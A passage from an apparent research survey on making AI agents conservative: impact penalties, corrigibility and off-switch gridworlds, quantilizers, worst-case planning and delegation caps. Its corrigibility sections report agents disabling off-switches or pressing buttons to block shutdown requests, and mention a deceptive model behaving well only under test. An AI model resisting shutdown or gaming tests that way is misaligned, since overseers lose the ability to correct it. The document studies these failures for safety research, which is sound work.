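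The paper says that λ goes to infinity as p goes to 0, and takes this to mean that an agent should be more conservative when it expects a later correction. This is backwards, because p/(1 − p) goes to 0 as p goes to 0, and goes to infinity only as p approaches 1.

The formula itself is correct. The assistant is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − p)^i, so R̄(s_i) has weight (1 − p)^i × γ^i in the total. The correction comes exactly at step i with probability (1 − p)^(i−1) × p, so V̄(s_i) has weight (1 − p)^(i−1) × p × γ^i. Dividing the weight on V̄ by the weight on R̄ gives p/(1 − p). The remark also contradicts the paper's observation, after theorem 3.7, that the assistant can't do better than maximize average reward as the expected correction time goes to infinity. Turner repeats the remark unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*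 (2022).

Leaving time for correction is a reason for an agent to hold back only if someone will eventually correct it, although a penalty would still limit the damage if nobody did. The argument is strongest when people watch the agent closely and can correct it quickly.

Suppose a fast path gives a reward of 1.0 now and leaves an average attainable value of 4, while a careful path gives 0.6 and leaves 6. The values of R′ for this step alone are as follows.

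| Chance of correction p | λ = p/(1 − p) | Fast path | Careful path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 1/6 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

The careful path earns 0.4 less reward but keeps 2 more units of attainable value. It is worth taking when 2λ is more than 0.4, which happens when p is above 1/6, that is, when the average wait is less than six steps.

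A much smaller p can be enough if the assistant could lose more attainable value. Attainable value is the sum of discounted rewards over the whole future, so with γ = 0.996 and rewards of at most 1 per step, it can be as high as 250. Even at p = 0.01, the penalty for losing all 250 would be about 2.5, which is more than the assistant could earn in any single step.

### Two gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested whether an AUP agent does well by this game's standard, though AUP is not a solution to the game and they acknowledge that they did not derive any existing method from it. They used two gridworlds from the earlier AUP experiments: Options, where the side effect is wedging the crate in a corner, and Damage, where it is bumping into the person.

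One agent maximized only the reward for reaching its goal. The other used AUP with 20 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.01. The experimenters assumed that a correction would come at step 10, and scored each agent by what it had earned on the true objective by then plus the most it could still earn afterwards. Neither agent had seen the true objective. They repeated this with 1,000 random true objectives, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They also tried the intended objective, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and its inverse.

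| AUP score minus ordinary score | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference, random objectives | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Median difference, random objectives | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the intended objective | +472 | +495 |
| Difference on its inverse | −2 | −20 |

On random objectives, AUP's results are good in Options, with a mean gain of around 6% of the highest possible score, which is about 250. In Damage, AUP had close to even odds of helping. It typically made almost no difference there, and the positive mean comes from a minority of objectives on which it helped a lot. The experimenters were unsure why the two gridworlds differed. The test also favors AUP somewhat, because the auxiliary goals came from the same distribution as the random objectives.

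The large gains on the intended objective are not surprising, since AUP was designed to avoid these side effects. The result for the inverse objective, which rewards the side effect, is more informative. The AUP agent misses out on that reward until the correction comes, but it can still cause the side effect afterwards, so it loses only 2 or 20 points. The ordinary agent loses more than 400 on the intended objective because it can't undo the side effect.

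### Preserving future tasks

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had started from the similar idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. In their method, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, and an unknown future task begins from the state the agent has left. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and it is worth γ^n if the agent needs n steps to get there. The agent earns an extra reward proportional to the average of these values over all states, so breaking a vase reduces this reward.

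Turner and his coauthors later described this as approximately a special case of theorem 3.9, with 1 − γ in the role of p.

The reward for future tasks brings back the problem of the sushi on the conveyor belt, because the agent can preserve every task involving the sushi by taking it from the customer. Krakovna's group prevented this with an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the state the world would be in if the real agent had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent earns the reward for that task only when both agents have reached the goal.

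Suppose γ = 0.9 and a goal is 3 steps away for the agent and 5 for the reference agent. The agent has to wait for the reference agent, so it earns 0.9^5 = 0.59 rather than 0.9^3 = 0.73. If the goal is instead 7 steps away for the agent, the agent earns only 0.9^7 = 0.48. The agent loses reward for falling behind the baseline but gains nothing for getting ahead of it. Once a person has eaten the sushi, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

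Krakovna and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in five gridworlds. Each number is how many times per episode, on average, the agent interfered (in Sushi) or caused a side effect (in the other four).

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, without a reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
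| For future tasks, with a reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and any push makes the starting state unreachable. An agent penalized only for being unable to return to the start gets the same penalty for any push, so it takes the quickest route and pushes the box into a corner. The future-tasks agent pushes the box to the side, where the agent can still move it. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. The neural network that replaced it was less reliable but still cut side effects there by about two-thirds.

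Chance events are a harder problem. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, but it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. It would need to know which case it was in, and Krakovna's group did not see how it could know that outside a simulation.

### Relaxing the penalty as evidence accumulates

In the delayed specification game, the assistant learns the true objective all at once. A penalty that acts as a regularizer in Barnett's sense would instead relax gradually as evidence about what people value improves.

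The game's formula has a similar effect even if p stays the same. Suppose only two objectives are possible. The fast path leaves 8 units of attainable value under objective A and none under objective B, while the careful path leaves 6 under either. If both objectives are equally likely, the averages are 4 and 6, as in the earlier example. As the agent becomes surer of A, the average for the fast path rises while the average for the careful path stays at 6. With immediate payoffs of 1.0 and 0.6 and p = 0.25, the agent switches to the fast path once it is more than 60% sure of A. At 75% the two averages are equal, so above that no weight on options would make the agent choose the careful path.

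This is reasonable if the evidence is good. But an agent that is 75% sure of A when the truth is B will destroy everything its designers wanted, and correction will come too late. A gradually relaxed penalty therefore needs an independent check on the agent's confidence. Overman and Bayati instead base λ on observed outcomes, so that it falls after safe steps and rises after losses.

### Would the agent accept a correction?

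The main objection to this argument is that an agent that preserves its own options may resist correction. An agent can't achieve anything once people switch it off, so it has to stay on to preserve its other options. Turner proves in his thesis that, in a wide range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. The 2022 paper on the game also warns that an agent that maximizes its attainable value may prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far for them to reach it.

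The game leaves out the problem of an assistant blocking correction. The human reveals the true objective at a time that doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, so the assistant couldn't block the correction. It also has no reason to try, because it aims to do well on the true objective, and learning that objective can only help.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes how an agent that is trying to maximize a person's utility, but is unsure what that utility is, will accept a shutdown request because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. This can fail when the agent and the person each have only part of the information. An agent with an impact penalty, by contrast, has a reason to avoid correction, because its goal is the proxy objective and a correction would stop it from earning proxy reward.

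AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, and an auxiliary goal would be worth 10 if the agent stayed on. The goal is worth 0 if the agent does nothing and 10 if it disables the switch. A measure that counts only losses would assign no penalty for disabling the switch, but AUP would penalize the change of 10. If the agent would have stayed on by default, AUP would also penalize it for switching itself off, since that lowers the goal's value from 10 to 0. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the decision to whoever controls the switch, if the penalty is larger than the proxy reward it could earn by staying on.

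*Conservative Agency* uses a gridworld called Correction to test whether a penalty stops an agent from disabling its off-switch. The agent is shut down after two time steps unless it disables the switch, which it must do to reach its goal in time. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at the task, as an AUP agent that could plan ahead did. Agents using relative reachability or a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce an agent's ability to do anything.

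The evidence for penalizing gains comes almost entirely from this one gridworld. The version of AUP that counted only losses passed the other four tests in the same paper. In the 2022 experiments, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the AUP formula, so that the agent was penalized for gains in average ability and rewarded for losses. The agent behaved exactly as before in both Options and Damage, so those tests can't show which kind of change a penalty should count.

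### What penalizing gains leaves open

A penalty on gains only works if the agent looks far enough ahead. In Correction, a version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Turner and colleagues calculate that in such a case the agent receives a penalty of only 1, instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor. The planning agents avoided the mistake by simulating nine steps of inaction and comparing the results. For the penalty to protect a switch that people might press next month, an agent would have to predict what happens over the whole month.

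The penalty also doesn't distinguish an off-switch from any other obstacle. If a falling crate were about to crush the agent, its designers would want it to move. But moving, like disabling the switch, would increase its abilities compared with doing nothing. Without information about which interruptions are corrections, the designers have to accept an agent that is either too passive about accidents or too willing to protect itself.

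Correction also tests only shutdown, but designers will often want to change the agent's objective and leave it running. The auxiliary values measure how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal if it tried. Replacing the main objective doesn't affect that, so blocking the replacement may hardly change the auxiliary values and may incur almost no penalty. The agent would still have a reason to block it because, as Hudson points out, almost any goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it.

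Hudson's own solution changes the agent's objective directly. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on its way to a target. A button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it presses the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it keeps returning to the tile to trigger more requests.

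Hudson's method has three steps:

- The designers let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on other ways of preventing one.
- They reward each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, whether or not it actually does.
- They add a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose walking straight to the target while refusing requests earns 0.9, and pressing the button first earns 0.7. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting requests, walking straight there and accepting them earns 0.91, the most the agent can get. The agent earns this reward as soon as it chooses the action and doesn't take later rewards into account, so it loses nothing if a shutdown follows. Hudson proves that the new goal performs as well as the original until an update arrives. The proof requires that the original goal place no value on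 its own survival. The designers must also ensure that every other way of blocking updates reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps an AUP-style penalty but doesn't rely on it to protect the off-switch. The agent has five separate aims, in order of weight: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the safety aims outweigh the task. The task reward has an upper limit, so no task can be valuable enough to justify disabling the switch.

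Nayebi proves that in a one-step game an agent with these five aims always waits for a person's decision before acting. This follows almost directly from the aims, since the most heavily weighted one gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting itself down. Getting an agent to learn the aims accurately is harder. Nayebi shows that the chance of a safety failure in that game is at most proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and in its planning.

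## What does it mean for an agent to be conservative?

A conservative agent gives up some expected reward under its proxy objective to reduce the harm it will do if that objective is wrong. A company that caps a manager's spending is conservative in the same sense, as is an engineer who builds a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. To formalize this idea, designers have to choose a fallback for the agent. It can stay close to doing nothing, stay close to behavior that people already trust, choose the plan with the best worst case, or leave the decision to a person. Each fallback makes a different assumption about what is safe, so conservative agents with different fallbacks can act differently in the same emergency.

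### Staying close to doing nothing

An agent with an impact penalty maximizes its proxy reward minus its weighted impact:

R(a) − λ × I(a)

With an inaction baseline, this assumes that things will go acceptably if the agent does nothing.

Naiff and Goel give reasons to think that an impact measure could be easier to get right than a full account of human values. The measure has to be accurate only for low-impact actions, because it just has to steer the agent away from all the others. People may also agree more about impact than about value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact.

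Naiff and Goel also consider it an advantage that a measure can safely overstate impact, but overstating impact is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When people need the agent to act, overstating the impact of a rescue can do as much harm as understating the impact of an accident.

### Staying close to trusted behavior

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stays close to a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to cure cancer but could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. People would almost never do this, so a quantilizer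 is unlikely to do it either, even if the proxy objective rates it highly.

Write D(a) for the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If the proxy objective leaves out some cost, and that cost is never negative, it follows that

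expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose engineers' decisions cause an average of $1,000 of damage that nobody thought to measure. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of those decisions will cause at most $10,000 on average, and one that picks from the top 1% will cause at most $100,000. The designers don't need to know what the damage is, but they need a base distribution (here, the engineers' decisions) whose average damage is low enough that they could accept 1/q times as much, where q is the fraction the quantilizer picks from.

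*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. Both *Embedded Agency* and Turner's *Reframing Impact* raise the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Turner also raises the problem that a larger share of plans could be catastrophic if the agent is already powerful. An action that was safe for a person with limited control may not be safe for a system that controls much more.

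*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers proxy objectives that can omit benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of people's usual actions have an omitted benefit of 100 and the other half have an omitted harm of 100. Their behavior looks harmless on average. But if the proxy objective prefers the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses 100 every time. Carey proves that a weaker version of the guarantee holds if the omitted benefits have an upper limit. If neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee.

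Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a faulty proxy. In one, a one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, though its true task was to hop forward without falling. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the proxy exploited the fault in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective. But a quantilizer did substantially better than simple imitation of people only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to the pinball task. These results support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give much less reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

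Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If the agent quantilizes each of n decisions separately, a harmful sequence can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, three decisions can make it up to a thousand times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening an agent's optimization restricts all of its planning, harmful or not, and that the protection is probably not worth the loss in performance.

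### Planning for the worst

An agent can also treat its objective as evidence about what the designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, but after she deploys it, the robot comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't cover.

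The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that led to good behavior on her test maps. Since those maps had no lava, a reward function that penalizes lava heavily would have worked just as well there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore considers both plausible. Maximizing its average reward over all the plausible functions would not make it cautious, because that is the same as maximizing a single averaged function. Instead, it chooses the plan ξ that maximizes

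min over w of r(ξ, w)

where w ranges over a sample of plausible reward functions and r(ξ, w) is the plan's reward under one of them. Crossing lava is terrible under at least one of these functions, so the robot goes around.

In the experiments, the robot avoided lava more often than one that took its reward function literally, even when its designer had given it no way to recognize lava as a category. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target.

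The worst case also depends on the reference point the robot compares each plan with, because rewards have no natural zero. If every reward function gives the starting state a value of zero, a robot that is very unsure will stay where it is, much like an agent with an impact penalty. If the reference point is the typical outcome on Alice's test maps, the robot tries to reproduce that outcome. The second reference point worked best in the experiments, probably because the new maps were similar to the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary by case.

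*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same idea to uncertainty about how the world works. Its agent assigns a probability to each of many models of its environment. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If it has four models with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, then at β = 0.95 it plans for the first three and ignores the last. At β = 0.98 it has to plan for all four.

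Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's models are able to represent, the probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent gave the true model at the start. The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c is the starting probability of this imaginary model divided by w. Until E happens, nothing the agent observes can count against the imaginary model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it and sees no value in causing E. The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it.

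The required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the designers need β = 0.9999999 to keep the probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w in practice by letting the agent watch a trusted person act first. The agent is also an idealization that nobody could run in a complex environment, and the theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers.

Both kinds of worst-case planning treat good surprises like bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

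### Asking or stopping

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the better use of a robot's uncertainty will be to ask its designer follow-up questions. Cohen and Hutter give an exact rule for when to hand over a decision. At each step, their agent compares two numbers between 0 and 1:

- X is an estimate of how well things would go if a mentor, such as a trusted person, made the decisions. The agent calculates it from a world-model and a model of the mentor that it draws at random according to its beliefs.
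- Y is the value of the agent's own best policy in the worst case.

It also draws a random positive number Z, and it lets the mentor act if

X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

Suppose X = 0.9, Y = 0.5, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent hands over if Z is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. If the worst case is worth nothing no matter what the agent does, it always hands over. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of handing over falls towards zero as the agent learns. They have no result about how long this takes.

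This assumes that the mentor is competent and available. In the theorem, the mentor acts at once and chooses the action, rather than approving a plan the agent has proposed. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never stumble into a dangerous sequence of actions alone might still not recognize it when someone else carries it out. A mentor could therefore approve a complicated plan from a capable agent when they shouldn't.

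### Four agents and a failing power grid

Suppose an agent manages a regional power grid. One line has failed and the neighboring lines are overloading. If nobody acts, the whole region will lose power in ten minutes. The agent can cut off one district, which contains a tenth of the homes and a hospital. It can lower the voltage everywhere, which gives every home a poorer supply. Or it can use an old connection to draw power from the next region, which may cause a blackout there.

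The agent's proxy objective counts only homes in its own region. Its designers didn't mention the hospital or the neighbors, so there are at least three plausible versions of what they want. The table gives each action's value under each version and how often human operators chose it during past faults.

| Action | Operators' past choices | Only homes count (proxy) | Hospital matters most | Neighbors count too | Worst case |
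|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off one district | 70% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Lower the voltage | 20% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the connection | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

An agent that simply maximized the proxy would open the connection.

Suppose an agent's impact penalty, with weight λ, is based on the share of the region's homes whose supply differs from the inaction baseline. Every home is dark under that baseline, so keeping the lights on counts as impact. Cutting off the district scores 0.9 − 0.9λ, lowering the voltage scores 0.8 − λ, and opening the connection scores 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the agent opens the connection, just as it would without a penalty. If λ is above 1, it lets the region go dark. It doesn't prefer either of the moderate actions at any weight. Lindner's group warned about this jump from a dangerous agent to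 an idle one.

It would help if the measure also counted the neighbors' homes. If there were as many of them, opening the connection would have an impact of 2 and score 1 − 2λ. The agent would then cut off the district at any weight λ between about 0.09 and 1, and the neighbors would be safe even though its objective ignores them. Above 1, it would still do nothing, because the measure treats the blackout as the normal course of events.

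A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 10% of the operators' past choices. That 10% is made up of the 1% of choices that opened the connection and 9 of the 70 percentage points that cut off a district, so the quantilizer cuts off the district 90% of the time and opens the connection 10% of the time. This is sensible if the current fault is like the earlier ones, but it makes a rare and possibly disastrous choice ten times as common.

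The worst-case planner lowers the voltage, since 0.7 is the best figure in the last column. All the values in the table are relative to doing nothing. If the designers measured them relative to cutting off a district, the operators' usual response, the worst case would be −0.1 for lowering the voltage and 0 for cutting off the district. The same planner with the same beliefs would then cut off the district.

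An agent that asks when the plausible objectives disagree about the best action would call the duty engineer, because two of the objectives favor the connection and one favors cutting off the district. This is probably the best of the four responses if the engineer answers in two minutes, but if the engineer takes fifteen, asking has the same result as doing nothing.

Designers could combine the methods. Lowering the voltage reduces the load on the lines, which may give the engineer time to answer. But to plan for this, the designers have to know that the grid can tolerate a lower voltage until the engineer answers. Making an agent conservative requires some knowledge of the domain, especially where people already depend on the agent.

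### Impact on the world and impact on people

The grid also shows why "impact" is hard to define. It can mean a change in the state of the world, as measured by Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables or by a count of the homes whose supply has changed. It can also mean a change in what people are able to achieve, which is the idea behind attainable utility preservation.

Measuring impact by physical change can easily give different results from measuring it by change in what people are able to do. Switching a town from one generator to an identical one changes the current in thousands of wires but doesn't change what residents can do. Changing one password in the control room alters almost nothing physically, but it could leave the engineers unable to restart the grid. A measure based on ability gets both cases right without a list of which wires and passwords matter.

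AUP measures how well the agent itself could pursue various goals, rather than measuring people's abilities directly. Naiff and Goel call this an indexical measure. The agent's abilities are often a good substitute for people's, since when a power grid fails, the agent running it can't do much either, but the two can differ. The ability account also separates how much an event matters to people from how much of it the agent caused. A blackout is a disaster for the people in it, but an agent with an inaction baseline records no impact if it merely let the blackout happen.

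Some people think such distinctions are the main reason to study impact. Readers who recommended *Reframing Impact* for the forum LessWrong's annual review of posts praised its conceptual clarity, and one said it had made them much more precise in talking about impact. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that impact penalties would do much to align AI directly. Hubinger argued that a penalty in the training objective won't necessarily restrain a model that ends up pursuing a different objective, but thought the mathematics of AUP could be very useful for checking whether an AI is value-neutral.

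The proposal divides an AI into an objective and an optimization procedure, which is the general machinery for achieving whatever objective it is given. A procedure is value-neutral if it helps all objectives about equally. Hubinger worried that AI might be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, than goals that are hard to specify, such as a good community. Even an AI that did as people asked could then shift resources towards the easy goals. To measure this for a procedure f, Hubinger takes a set of objectives y and calculates

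standard deviation over y of [ V_y(f) − V_y(∅) ]

where V_y(f) is the value that objective y gets from using the procedure and V_y(∅) is its value if nothing is done. AUP averages the sizes of such differences, while Hubinger's formula measures how unequal they are. If a procedure adds 5 to each of three objectives, the average change is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. If it adds 10, 5 and 0, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 4.1. The two procedures have the same impact, but the second one favors some goals over others.

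The proposal has several problems. Hubinger noted that if the set includes goals that nobody can advance, such as building perpetual motion machines, even a fair procedure will look biased. A deceptive model might also behave neutrally only when it detects a test. Another researcher doubted that anyone could separate an AI's optimization from its objective well enough to test one without the other. Hubinger listed experiments as future work.

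Barnett included conceptual clarity among his four roles for impact research, but he also raised a more general objection to it, that any research could claim to clarify concepts. A good reply has to point to something that people would build or test differently because of the concept. The ability account meets this standard because it led to a penalty that does not need a list of important physical variables. Value-neutrality has given researchers a quantity to measure, but they have not yet measured it.

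### Conservatism in written instructions

Developers of current language models also ask for caution in plain words. Naiff and Goel saw an early example in ChatGPT's stock refusals, which they described as falling back on a do-nothing action. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that such unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that the risk of too much caution is as real as the risk of harm.

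Anthropic treats inaction as a safe fallback in one situation, when it asks Claude to pause or stop. Claude should then comply, though it can say so if it disagrees. Anthropic's reasons are that the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism and that this "null action" is rarely harmful. An exception would be an agent in charge of a failing power grid, where stopping could do harm.

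Other passages in the constitution resemble the remaining definitions. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should be more wary of instructions that unlock unusual behavior than of instructions to be more careful. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about others it notices, but Claude should not necessarily fix those too. This is close to avoiding side effects, though the constitution bases it on what the user is likely to want.

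OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, explicitly lists controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds (OpenAI, October 2025 version). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents, which should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The summary of the August 2026 update to the Model Spec in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this guidance.

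A penalty term needs a numerical measure, a baseline and a weight, and the agent's planning or training applies them to every action, including those the designers never imagined. A written instruction leaves all three to the model's judgment, which can be a great advantage. A language model that has read about blackouts can understand that a careful grid operator wouldn't let one spread, whereas the penalized agent treated the blackout as its baseline.

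The disadvantage of an instruction is that nobody can calculate a bound from it. With a penalty, the agent's measured impact is at most B/λ if it maximizes the penalized reward. An instruction to act carefully has no λ, and whether a model follows it depends on how well its training worked. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

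Strict rules are more predictable than judgment and make violations easier to spot, but they can lead to bad results in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic generally favors judgment, but Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when errors would be so severe that predictability is critical, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. An impact penalty is an especially rigid kind of rule, so by the same reasoning it would suit an agent that could do severe damage and whose judgment its designers have little reason to trust. Overman and Bayati's panel of overseers falls between rules and judgment because it puts judgment inside a penalty formula.

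## What does the economics of delegation say about restricting a misaligned agent?

In economic models of delegation, a simple limit on what an agent may do can make a misaligned agent useful when it would otherwise do more harm than good. The limit doesn't change the agent's objective, and the designers don't need to know exactly how misaligned it is. But they must be able to enforce the limit and know which of the agent's options are extreme.

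### Holmström's problem

Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace these models to the economist Bengt Holmström, who set out the problem in a doctoral thesis in 1978 and a paper in 1984. A principal has a decision to make, but only the agent can see the circumstances, and the agent has different preferences. The principal can't pay the agent according to the outcome, so it fixes a set of allowed actions, called the delegation set, and the agent picks the one it likes best. Holmström found conditions under which the best delegation set is a single interval, such as every budget up to some maximum. He also showed that the more closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, the more discretion the principal should allow.

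A very small delegation set is safe, but it wastes what the agent knows. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that an agent needs freedom of action to be useful, and that this freedom causes trouble when the agent is misaligned.

Suppose an AI agent buys electricity for a factory a day ahead. The factory will need θ units, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can forecast θ exactly, but the designers can't. If the agent buys a units, the designers lose (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent's proxy objective puts too much weight on avoiding shortages, so the agent aims for θ + b, where b is its bias. It can buy any amount, and can also sell, which counts as a negative purchase.

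Now let the designers cap purchases at c. The agent buys θ + b if the cap allows it, and c if not. There are two cases:

- If θ is below c − b, the agent gets its way and buys b too much, which costs b².
- If θ is above c − b, the agent buys exactly c, which costs (c − θ)².

Averaging over all values of θ gives the expected loss,

L(c) = (c − b) × b² + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is zero at c = 1 − b, so this is the best cap if b is at most 0.5. With this cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

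Whenever the cap binds, the agent buys the same amount, so the best cap equals the average need on those days. A cap of 1 − b meets this condition. With b = 0.3, for example, the cap is 0.7. It binds when θ is between 0.4 and 1, and the average of that range is 0.7.

| Arrangement, with b = 0.3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.090 |
| No agent, always buy 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.072 |
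| Cap of 0.7 | 0.054 |

With full discretion, this agent is worse than no agent, because its bias does more harm than its perfect forecasts do good. With the best cap, it is clearly better than no agent. The cap only removes the largest purchases, which the factory needs least often. It leaves the agent's bias unchanged, so on days when the factory needs less than 0.4, the agent still buys 0.3 too much.

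Half of the improvement comes from a cap of 1, which rules out only purchases that are never right. The designers also have a lot of room for error, since any cap between about 0.43 and 1.13 makes the agent better than no agent. But a cap of 0.4 is so tight that the designers lose as much as with full discretion.

In general, an agent with full discretion is worth using only if b is below about 0.29, while an agent under the best cap is worth using for any b below 0.5. Above that, the designers can do no better than to buy 0.5 every day, which doesn't require an agent.

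### An agent with an unknown bias

So far the designers have known b, which is unrealistic if the misspecification is a mistake they haven't noticed. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out the best cap when the designers have only a probability distribution over b. It is

c = 1 − √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the bias. The formula requires that no possible bias be larger than the resulting cap.

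Suppose b is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chance. The mean is 0.3, as before, and the variance is 0.04, so the best cap is 1 − √0.13, or about 0.64.

| Bias | Full discretion | Cap of 0.64 | Best cap if the bias were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| Average | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.046 |

The cap raises the designers' expected loss by 0.011 if the agent turns out to be well aligned and lowers it by 0.158 if it doesn't. Not knowing the agent's bias matters little once there is a cap. Replacing a known bias of 0.3 with uncertainty between these two cases raises the expected loss from 0.090 to 0.130 under full discretion, but only from 0.054 to 0.057 with the best cap in each case.

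More uncertainty about the agent's bias can even reduce the designers' expected loss. If the bias is known to be 0.35, the best cap leaves an expected loss of 0.065. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, the best cap leaves 0.062. The designers gain when the bias is small, because the agent then uses its discretion well, and the cap limits their loss when the bias is large. This happens only when the average bias or the uncertainty is already high.

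Designers still have reason to try to understand their agents. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that lowering the average bias and reducing the uncertainty each make the other more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, so designers gain more from knowing what it will do with its freedom.

### Testing the agent first

The designers can't find out the agent's bias just by asking it before they set the cap. If every agent can claim any bias, a single cap is at least as good as any menu of delegation sets that depends on the answer, under the same condition on the size of the bias. The designers want a tighter cap for a more biased agent, but a more biased agent has more to gain from a looser one, so it will claim whatever bias gets it the loosest cap.

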